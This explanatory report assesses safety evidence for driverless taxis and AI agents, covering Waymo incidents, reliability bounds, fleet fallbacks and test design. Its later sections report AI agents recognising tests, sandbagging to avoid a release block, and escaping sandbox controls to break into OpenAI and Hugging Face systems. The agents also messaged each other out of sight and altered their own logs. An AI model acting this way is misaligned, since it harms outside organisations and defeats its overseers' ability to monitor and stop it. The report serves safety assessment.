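The case is a poor example of an unforeseen condition. Forecasters had warned of the flood, Waymo had published a simulated flood two months earlier, and the car detected the flood but responded badly. The case does show that a rare condition can be very dangerous, since a passenger in that car could have drowned.

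### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) described Waymos stopping with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

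The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Afterward it began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

This comes closer to an unforeseen condition, because Waymo had planned for dark signals but apparently not for so many at once. But anyone who compared the number of cars with the number of assistants could have predicted the backlog. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly".

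The next table sets these two cases beside the Uber and Cruise accidents.

| Case | Could an outsider have listed the condition? | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe, 2018 | Yes, people often cross away from crosswalks. | The software did not allow for it. |
| Cruise in San Francisco, 2023 | Partly. A person trapped under a car is easy to imagine, but the way she got there was unusual. | The car pulled over with her underneath. |
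| Waymo in San Francisco, 2025 | Yes, by working out how many cars would need help at once. | Remote staff could not answer fast enough. |
| Waymo in San Antonio, 2026 | Yes, forecasters had issued warnings. | The car slowed for the water but did not stop. |

Four well-known cases are not a representative sample, but none of them involved a condition that was beyond anyone's foresight.

### The source of the "over 90%" figure

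Liu and colleagues claim that over 90% of driverless-car crashes happen in ordinary conditions. They use this figure to argue against testing mainly rare situations, because software that nobody can interpret may also fail in routine driving.

The source cited for "over 90%" is *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024). Its closest results are that about 5% of the crashes happened at work zones or places disrupted by an earlier incident, and that 1.8% involved inattention or poor driving. Excluding both groups leaves about 93%, which is probably where the figure comes from.

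Many of the 2,100 crashes behind these percentages are not evidence about driverless software. In 1,001 of them, the car had only driver assistance, which a person has to supervise. The other 1,099 involved cars built to drive themselves, but a person was often driving. For example, a person was at the controls in 72% of the crashes where one of these cars hit a human-driven vehicle from behind.

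Separating the two groups strengthens Liu and colleagues' point. The share of crashes at disrupted places appears to be about 7.5 percentage points higher for driver assistance. If so, that share was only about 1.4% for the self-driving group, close to the 1.3% for human drivers. Abdel-Aty and Ding also found that dawn, dusk and turning, which any engineer could list as conditions, were more strongly associated with self-driving cars' crashes than with human drivers' crashes.

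But these figures are weak evidence about the worst crashes, because in 94% of the cases nobody had more than a minor injury. If crashes in unusual conditions were about 13 times as likely as other crashes to kill someone, they would cause half the deaths despite being only 7% of the cases. Abdel-Aty and Ding don't break down severe injuries by condition in a way that would test this.

Their figures also don't show whether unusual places are more dangerous per mile, because that depends on how much of the driving takes place there.

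### Catastrophic failures in distributed software

Ordinary software provides better evidence about severity. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan et al., 2015) examined 198 user-reported failures in distributed systems, which spread data and work across many computers. These systems were designed to keep working when a component failed.

Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of those, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. Some of the error-handling code was empty or contained only a reminder to finish it.

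According to Papers We Love's summary of the research, *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, a reviewer could have spotted the mistake in 35% of the catastrophic failures without knowing the system in detail. Tests that ran every line of the relevant error-handling code would have exposed another 23%. Simple checks could therefore have caught 58% of the failures, or about 28 of the 48.

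Most of the failures needed an unusual sequence of several events with particular inputs, according to *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2021), a set of reading notes on the research. Even if no developer would have thought of that sequence, a tester could have triggered the error directly and watched the software mishandle it.

It is easy to say after a failure that a test would have caught it. Yuan and colleagues went further and built a program that searches for the same simple mistakes. It found 143 new bugs and bad practices, which developers confirmed or fixed.

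The two Waymo cases followed a similar course to the database outages, although an outage is very different from a road death and engineers can't read through a neural network for empty error handlers. In San Antonio the car detected the water, and in San Francisco the cars requested help, but the next step failed both times. The taxi company should test what its cars do after they detect a problem, even if it can't list everything that might cause one.

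### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

More generally, Koopman worries that if there are enough unlisted conditions and each is rare enough, fixing the system for one at a time hardly improves safety.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines cars that meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. They drive a billion miles in testing, and engineers fix each kind of surprise once they see it. A kind that occurs at rate $\lambda$ per mile stays hidden for $T$ miles with probability $e^{-\lambda T}$. The table's top and bottom rows are Koopman's examples, and the same formula gives the rows between them.

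| Kinds of surprise | How often each one occurs | Share seen in a billion miles | Average miles between surprises after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Once per 100 million miles | Nearly all | 22 billion |
| 1,000 | Once per billion | 63% | 2.7 million |
| 10,000 | Once per 10 billion | 10% | 1.1 million |
| 100,000 | Once per 100 billion | 1% | 1.01 million |

All four cars were equally dangerous at the start. A hundred repairs practically eliminate the surprises in the top row, while about a thousand repairs reduce the danger by 1% in the bottom row. A distribution has a heavy tail when very rare events make up a large share of the total, as they do in the bottom row.

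Koopman and Wagner apply this to the unknown hazardous scenarios of ISO 21448. If the distribution of these scenarios has a heavy tail, a company might not be able to afford to find enough of them to be confident that its cars are safe, even if everything it knows suggests they are.

Nobody has shown which row real roads resemble. One of Koopman's slides has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", but in his later essay he writes with more certainty that the number of edge cases is, for practical purposes, infinite. The Good-Turing estimate could help show which row fits. If new types of event stopped appearing in the taxi company's log after a few hundred million miles, the company's roads would look more like the top row.

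The argument also assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. Suppose the 100,000 kinds in the bottom row fall into 100 classes, such as "large object in the lane", and one repair covers a whole class. Each class would then occur once per 100 million miles, as in the top row, and the repairs would work as well as they do there. In the 2018 post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman accepts that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations will help.

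The most important question about the heavy tail is therefore how far repairs generalise. A car that stops for any large object can handle a sofa, even if nobody tested it with one. But Waymo's June repair for closed lanes did not cover the arrangements its cars encountered in November. Koopman suspects that faulty behaviour is especially hard to correct by adding training data in systems trained end to end, where one network takes in sensor data and produces driving decisions.

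*What's hard about long tails*, an online debate, includes another objection, that releasing software full of bugs and fixing them as they appear has worked very well for large technology firms. The reply is that such software doesn't need to be highly reliable. That seems right for a shopping site, where a rare failure loses a sale.

Waymo's live record is a better reason to doubt the most pessimistic version of the argument, because it covers every condition the cars met, listed or not. The 95% upper bound on crashes with serious injuries was about 0.03 per million miles, so unlisted conditions can't have been causing many more than that on those streets, however many kinds there were. The record isn't comparably reassuring about deaths, or about a new city where the cars would meet different conditions.

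### The Bishop and Bloomfield bound

The formula behind Koopman's table can also give an upper limit on the remaining risk if the number of faults is known. Bishop and Bloomfield derived this limit in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* without assuming anything about how often each fault causes a failure.

Consider a fault that causes failures at rate $\lambda$ per mile. It matters after $T$ miles only if it has stayed hidden, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is

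$$\lambda e^{-\lambda T}.$$

A frequent fault will almost certainly have appeared by then, and engineers will have repaired it. A very rare fault has probably survived but seldom causes a failure. The worst fault lies between them. Setting the derivative, $(1-\lambda T)e^{-\lambda T}$, to zero gives $\lambda = 1/T$, and at that rate the contribution is $1/(eT)$, where $e$ is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more, so if there were $N$ faults at the start,

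$$\text{expected failure rate after } T \text{ miles} \le \frac{N}{eT}.$$

With 10 faults and 100 million miles, the limit is $10/(2.718 \times 100{,}000{,}000)$, or 3.7 failures per 100 million miles. In that worst case, each fault causes a failure once per 100 million miles, and an average of 3.7 of the ten remain.

This is a limit on the average failure rate, so an unlucky company could have a higher rate. It also counts failures of any severity. If one failure in a hundred kills somebody, 3.7 failures would cause an average of 0.037 deaths.

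The derivation rests on three assumptions:

- The cars keep meeting the same mix of situations.
- Engineers notice and correctly repair each fault the first time it causes a failure.
- Removing one fault does not change how often the others cause failures.

Bishop and Bloomfield worked out what happens when some of these assumptions don't hold. If each fault has to cause five failures before engineers repair it, the limit is five times higher, or 18 failures per 100 million miles. If a repair introduces a new fault, the count of miles for that fault starts from zero. Ten million miles after a bad repair, the new fault alone could contribute up to 3.7 failures per 100 million miles, as much as the original ten together.

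Moving to a new city has the same effect for faults that only that city's conditions can trigger. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the limit to hold again once the software has run long enough in all its uses, but passengers will be riding in the cars before then. They consider their assumptions most suitable for simple, mass-produced software whose faults are easy to diagnose, and a driverless taxi's software does not fit that description.

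They compared the limit with data from an experiment on three versions of a program, which had 31 different faults between them. Most of the observed times to failure were longer than the minimum their theory predicted. They also calculated that if the faults' rates were spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the limit would be about four times too pessimistic. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, obtained a less pessimistic limit by assuming that the rates follow a log-normal distribution.

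The taxi company's main difficulty is estimating $N$. Engineers can estimate the number of faults in a conventional program from information such as its length, but nobody can count the situations in which a learned driving system would fail. With the 100,000 kinds of surprise in Koopman's bottom row, the limit after a billion miles is one failure per 27,000 miles. The cars already failed far less often than that before any repairs, so the limit is useless in this case. The limit could still help with a small part of the car, such as conventional software that brings it to a stop, if engineers can estimate the number of faults in that part and its use stays stable.

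### Hazard analysis of interactions

Since nobody can count the unlisted conditions, the company has to make them fewer or less dangerous. It can find more of them before the system drives by using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. STPA is meant to find possible accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to each controller. For every command in the diagram, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, not to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or stop it too soon. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could happen.

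For the taxi company, one command is the remote assistant's "go ahead" at a dark junction. An analyst who asks when a late answer would be dangerous will think of a car waiting in the middle of the junction. One obvious reason an answer might be late is that many other cars need help at the same time, and the analyst can find this problem without imagining a fire at a substation.

This kind of analysis also suits Waymo's closed-lane errors in May 2026, because the company told NHTSA in a filing that one cause was the priority its cars gave to avoiding other hazards. Moving away from a hazard is usually right, but it is dangerous when the way out leads through a work zone. A list of separate hazards could include both of these and still miss that avoiding one can lead the car into the other.

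These examples are weak evidence for STPA, because it is easy to fit an analysis to an accident that has already happened. A fairer test would be to give independent analysts the design of an earlier release, without telling them what went wrong later, and count how many of the later faults they find. STPA can also miss whatever people leave out of its diagram. If the diagram shows one car and one assistant, the analysts may never consider what happens with a thousand cars.

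### Detectors of unfamiliar input

A car could also try to recognise situations it wasn't trained for. Some detectors measure how far the new sensor data are from the training data. Others run several networks on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a warning. If the distance or disagreement passes a threshold, the car slows down, stops or asks for help.

Koopman's essay describes two ways data can be unfamiliar. A car trained on dry roads and in heavy rain may encounter a frozen road, which is unlike either, or a damp road after the rain has stopped, which lies between the two. The frozen road should be easier to detect as unfamiliar because it is further from the training data.

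Unfamiliar combinations of ordinary things are harder to detect than strange objects. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The car should stop at the fixed sign and go when the way is clear, but it has to wait for the worker's sign to change. The person, the pole and the sign are familiar in both scenes, so a detector that looks for strange objects would not flag either one.

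Koopman also warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar situations. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. If a system doesn't detect a person, that person can't trigger a request for help. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), a study of drones, notes that it was still unclear how closely a system's measured uncertainty corresponds to whether it is unsafe.

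False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Suppose a dangerous unfamiliar situation arises once per 100,000 miles, and a detector catches nine in ten of them but raises a false alarm every 1,000 miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would meet 40 of these situations. The detector would miss four of them and raise 4,000 false alarms. Remote staff who see more than a hundred false alarms for every real one may stop looking carefully.

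An assessor can test a detector by withholding some kinds of situation from its training, then checking how often it recognises them as unfamiliar. The result applies to situations as strange as the ones withheld, so the assessor should withhold odd combinations of familiar things as well as odd objects.

### Fallbacks in a whole fleet

A fallback is what a system does when it can't continue normally. Fallbacks are useful because one response can cover many causes, including ones nobody has listed. For example, a car that stops safely whenever its lane is blocked doesn't need to identify the obstacle.

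In his 2018 slides, Koopman describes a design similar to the simple safety subsystem that Zhao and colleagues suggested. A learned component drives the car, and a simpler conventional program checks that it stays within limits engineers have defined as safe, taking over if it doesn't. Like that subsystem, the checker still needs accurate information about the surroundings, and Koopman calls perception a uniquely difficult problem for safety assurance.

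A fallback can also be dangerous. Pulling over is usually sensible, but Cruise's car pulled over with a woman underneath it, and the Waymo that stopped on US 101 caused a crash behind it.

A driverless taxi's main fallback in strange situations is a remote assistant. Koopman thinks robotaxis still need them outside very restricted areas. He says the car has to detect when it needs help, and the assistant has to understand the scene, have the time and the controls to resolve it, and avoid mistakes that the car can't correct. In the January school-bus case in Austin, the car requested help in time, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. During the San Francisco power cut, assistants answered the cars' requests too late.

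That second failure happens only in a fleet. Suppose the taxi company has 600 cars and 20 remote assistants, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. Together the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once an hour, so the assistants receive 10 requests a minute and answer almost at once.

A small power cut then affects 60 of the cars, which each request help once every 10 minutes. The total rises to 15 requests a minute, still well within what the assistants can handle. If the company judged its fallback by this experience, it would conclude that the fallback works.

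When the power fails across the whole city, each of the 600 cars needs help after every 10 minutes of driving. Together they would make 60 requests a minute, but the assistants can answer only 40. The queue grows until 200 cars are stopped and the 400 still moving make only 40 new requests a minute. Each request then takes about five minutes. The stopped cars hold up other traffic, possibly including ambulances.

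| Cars in the fleet, with 20 assistants | Cars stopped during a citywide power cut | Average time to resolve a request |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 15 | About 30 seconds |
| 600 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 1,200 | 800 | 20 minutes |

The individual cars and assistants are the same in every row. If a company doubles its fleet without hiring more assistants, a fallback that used to work can block traffic across the city. Engineers won't discover this by testing one car at a dark junction, in simulation or on a track, however many times they repeat the test.

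Adding assistants would help, but most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. The company could also make its cars ask less often. If each of the 600 cars asked once every 20 minutes, the assistants would receive 30 requests a minute and could keep up. Waymo took this approach when it gave its cars information about power cuts. However, a car that asks less often also gets less help when it is wrong.

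An earthquake could be worse, because it might cut the mobile network as well as the power. Remote staff could then not answer any requests, and each car would stay where it was after its first one. At the same request rate, about 95% of the fleet would be stopped within half an hour. The company can rehearse this safely by sending its remote staff simulated requests from every car at once, then cutting the connection. An assessor should ask to see the results and a plan for getting the cars off the road when remote staff can't contact them.

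## Testing AI software agents in sandboxes and in live use

A driverless taxi company can choose the streets where its cars will drive. It is much harder to set such limits for a software agent, which is a language model connected to tools. The model reads a request, chooses an action such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result and chooses again until it finishes the task or stops without finishing. Its operating domain is whatever users ask for and whatever its tools can reach. A developer can narrow that domain by removing tools, but can't list the requests in advance, and people may ask for different things once a model becomes more capable.

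Developers test agents mainly in sandboxes, which are computing environments kept apart from real systems. Every copy of an agent runs the same release and shares its faults, as the cars in a fleet do. But a popular agent may have far more copies running than any fleet has cars, so a small failure rate can still mean many failures a day.

### Ten thousand clean runs

Suppose a developer runs an agent 10,000 times in a sandbox and sees no failures. By the zero-failure rule, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If the developer then deploys the agent in a service that handles a million runs a day, the test result is compatible with up to 300 failures a day.

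| Clean test runs | 95% upper bound | Failures a day this allows | Time the live service takes to do as many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 | 14 minutes |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 | 1 day |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 0.03, or about one a month | 100 days |

The last column shows that developers could collect live evidence quickly. Waymo needed years to collect 271 million driverless miles, while this service would complete 271 million runs in nine months. But at that pace, if the true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, users would also meet a failure about every five minutes from the first day.

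The zero-failure rule also requires each run to be an independent draw from real use, and sandbox runs often aren't. If the 10,000 runs are 100 tasks repeated 100 times each, and failure depends mostly on the task, the developer has closer to 100 observations. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3%, or 30,000 failures a day. Even with 10,000 different tasks, the calculation works only if the agent acts in the sandbox as it would in live use.

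### How well models tell a test from real use

In practice, assessors of language models have to worry that a model behaves better because it is being tested, which is seldom a concern with driverless cars. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can search that reasoning for remarks about being tested.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported on remarks by OpenAI's o3 model that it was being tested. They used alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. One checks whether the model will falsify a log to hide a breach of a limit. They tested versions of o3 from a stage of training that aimed to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) recounts that during this stage,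 the share of runs in which the model remarked that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero in ordinary tests of ability, so the increase was specific to alignment tests. In the released o3, reasoning about being tested also changed how often the model misbehaved.

A model can recognize a test without remarking on it, so such remarks are an incomplete measure of its awareness. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a newer language model makes them in safety tests and in real use, and warns that their absence is not evidence that the model is unaware. In the log test, o3's reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% of runs late in that training stage to 2.7% at release, and its misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped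 writing that reasoning down.

Another approach is to ask models where a transcript came from. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models questions about the origin of each one. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones. In an earlier benchmark, Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

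In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI found an even sharper division between tests and real use in the company's own data. They had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, and it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

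These figures measure what models can detect when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, which assumes that the models answer honestly. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity don't have to ask. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models studied, a simple statistical classifier could use this activity to tell test prompts from real ones. This result alone doesn't show that the difference affects behaviour, but Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing such internal signals changed how models behaved on safety tests.

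### What recognition does to a good result

In the worst case, an agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The recognised runs then provide no evidence about real use. If it recognises a share $r$ of $n$ clean runs, the upper bound becomes

$$\frac{3}{n(1-r)}.$$

If the agent recognises half of 10,000 clean runs as tests, the bound doubles from 3 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. If it recognises 99%, only 100 runs count, and the bound is 3%. At that recognition rate, the developer would need a million clean runs to get back to 3 in 10,000. If the agent recognises every run, more runs will not help.

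Real agents are unlikely to be this extreme, since a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. But nobody knows $r$ for unprompted recognition, or how much of the good behaviour depends on recognising the test. An assessor can calculate the bound for several values of $r$ and check whether the safety claim still holds.

According to Igor Ivanov's forum post about Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo Research could not properly assess its alignment. Apollo's judgment that the tests could not support a conclusion seems right, because a clean result would have reassured anyone who didn't know how often the model had mentioned the test.

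Recognizing a test can also make an agent's results look too bad. An agent may do something harmful because it believes it is in a simulation where nothing has consequences. In some of o3's tests, misconduct rose along with reasoning about the grading. In one, the model learned that a high score would stop its release. Between the late training stage and release, its reasoning about grading or oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and its misconduct, such as answering badly on purpose, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. An assessor therefore can't correct for recognition by marking every good result down a little.

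### Tests built from usage records

If models recognise tests because they look artificial, developers can build tests from real requests. Williams and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Other models then grade the replies for misconduct. After release, OpenAI applies the same graders to real conversations and compares the rate of misconduct with the rate in testing.

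This method resembles Waymo's replay of recorded drives, and it greatly reduces how often the model recognises that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Mentions of being in an alignment test appeared in 0.007% of the simulated conversations and 0.018% of the real ones, compared with 26.8% in a set of conventional tests for scheming.

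Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misconduct before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model came out. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

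The comparison with other forecasts is more mixed. Where a kind of misconduct had become at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older method, which reuses difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, was correct in 7 of 13. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor was about as accurate overall as the simulation. Williams and colleagues attribute this largely to many of the rates having stayed similar and to a fixed bias in the simulation that mainly affects categories with little change. The simulation was still more accurate than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes. Developers most need to know about these categories, but 11 is a small sample.

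The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real computing environments. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

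A forecast can also match the outcome when both rates are too low, because the same graders measure both and may overlook the same kind of misconduct each time.

The method is harder to apply to agents, whose work can depend on hundreds of tool calls. Giving an unreleased agent real tools could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. It tried this on about 120,000 records of employees using a coding agent. At first, a model that had to pick the real record from a pair wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, nearly chance, once the simulator had a copy of the original code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This is good evidence that the simulations are realistic, but only for requests like those that OpenAI's own staff made.

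Outside assessors don't have a company's records. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a transcript looked depended on which company's model had begun it, even after a different model had rewritten the last nine messages. An assessor measuring whether a model recognizes tests should therefore use conversations from the same family of models where possible.

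Developers can also build tests from real failures. After incidents with a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into tests. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is better evidence than passing invented tests, but it covers only failures that somebody has already noticed.

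### Forecasting behaviour too rare to sample

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At a million messages a day, behaviour at that limit would occur five times daily. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones, yet a service handling a million conversations a day would produce one every ten days on average.

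In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a smaller sample of requests. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so each request has its own probability of producing the harmful behaviour. A request with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will usually pass a single test. A developer who estimates these probabilities, instead of recording a pass or a fail, can identify the riskiest requests in the sample and use extreme value theory to extrapolate from them to a larger number of requests.

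Suppose the riskiest request in a typical batch of 1,000 produces harm once in 10,000 attempts, and the riskiest in a batch of 10,000 does so once in 1,000 attempts. If the highest probability keeps rising tenfold with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of a day's million requests will produce harm once in ten attempts. If it only triples with each further tenfold increase, the figure will be about one in 110. The sample isn't enough to tell which is right, which is also why estimates from near misses were so sensitive to the shape of the curve.

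Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could do more to test how well the curve fits and to show how uncertain the forecast is. The forecast also assumes that future requests will resemble past ones. They compare forecasting with searching directly for harmful behaviour, which may find cases too rare ever to occur in use, or miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. Because the two methods depend on different assumptions, a developer can learn something by using both. Jones and colleagues suggest, among other improvements, forecasting on more natural requests and in real time as use grows. Their method therefore has less of a track record than OpenAI's simulation, which has been checked against real conversations after a release.

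### When a test becomes live operation

A simulated taxi can't hit a real person, but an agent in a sandbox uses the same kinds of commands it would use on real systems, so if the sandbox has a gap, the agent's actions have real effects.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

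For the test, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards used in its products, to measure what the models could do. It says those safeguards would have detected the behaviour. The test was therefore more dangerous than the product in one respect, and we can't use its outcome to estimate how often the released product would do the same.

METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An assessor would have been badly wrong to count the 1,200 agents as independent runs, because one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did.

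The agents recognised that they were being tested, but this did not restrain them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI's version did not. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack. An agent that has no acceptable way to stop is like a driverless taxi with no fallback, so developers should give agents a way to stop when they can't finish a task.

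After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in six runs. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left it open. The models mostly assumed that the real systems were part of the exercise.

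The three models reacted differently to signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A newer internal model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic about that progression, but accepts that three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison.

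Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If such runs came at random, a sample of 10,000 would have had about a 65% chance of containing none. The chance was probably higher, because four of the six came from one scenario. A test of ordinary size can therefore easily miss a serious outcome. This rate doesn't predict how often released agents would break into anything, since Anthropic had instructed these agents to attack and left off the safeguards its public models have.

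### Logs, replay and withdrawal

Software agents seem easier to control than vehicles in one respect. A developer can log everything an agent does, replay it, and immediately withdraw a bad release from its own servers. If that works, live errors should do less harm, because the agent will run fewer times between the first error and the repair.

The incidents of 2026 partly support this. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. A road-safety investigator could not search months of driving that quickly without complete recordings. But the earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in the logs for roughly three months or more. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the incidents either.

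OpenAI had several chances to act before the breach. The dates come from its two accounts of the incident, including OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff link it to the test and advise that they don't need to stop the run. |
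| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service. It makes repairs and resumes testing two days later. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach, before OpenAI knows of its own part in it. |
| 19 to 20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the breach and stop the test. |
| 23 to 25 July | OpenAI shuts down the model family, then all training and use of the main model. |
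| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family. |

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, monitoring raised an alarm about the right activity, but the people who saw the early signs didn't stop the test. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand what the agents' messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concluded from the technical report that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings.

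An incident involving a Medicare portal came to light more slowly. It happened in June, the developer learned of it in August, and the government heard in September. Based on the months alone, the harm could have continued unnoticed for one to three months.

These delays matter more for agents than for cars because agents' exposure builds up so fast. In a service that does a million runs a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs would happen about 90 times in nine days. OpenAI took that long after the breach began to connect it with its agents. Agents weren't obviously faster to withdraw than vehicles either. Waymo restricted its freeway driving the day after seven cars entered closed lanes, while OpenAI took until 29 July to find the last version of its model. Shutting a model down also can't retrieve data that an agent has already copied.

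Unlike a taxi with its camera recordings, a software agent may be able to alter its own logs. The agents in the Hugging Face incident looked for ways to do this, and METR found that they had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the alterations it saw were small, but developers should still keep a second record that the agent can't reach and compare the two. METR's investigators also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they say those agents were often unreliable.

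Replay is also limited because the websites, tools and other agents involved may respond differently when a developer runs the same request again. With 1,200 agents influencing one another, replaying just one would leave out most of what caused its behaviour.

According to The Decoder, METR has since called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. An assessor can also test a developer's response before anything goes wrong. The developer plants a harmless but forbidden action in the logs without telling the staff on duty, and the assessor measures how long they take to notice it, understand it and stop the run. OpenAI's response on 27 June would have passed the test for noticing the action but failed the one for stopping the run.

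## Deciding on release in stages

The taxi company now has a record from other cities, a supervised trial in the new one, simulation results and a hazard analysis. Each leaves a gap that more evidence of the same kind won't fill, but the assessor still has to make a decision. The assessor can approve the release in stages instead of giving a plain yes or no. The company can put 100 cars on the road this week, and the assessor can use the results to decide how many it may run next week.

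### A safety case for the new city

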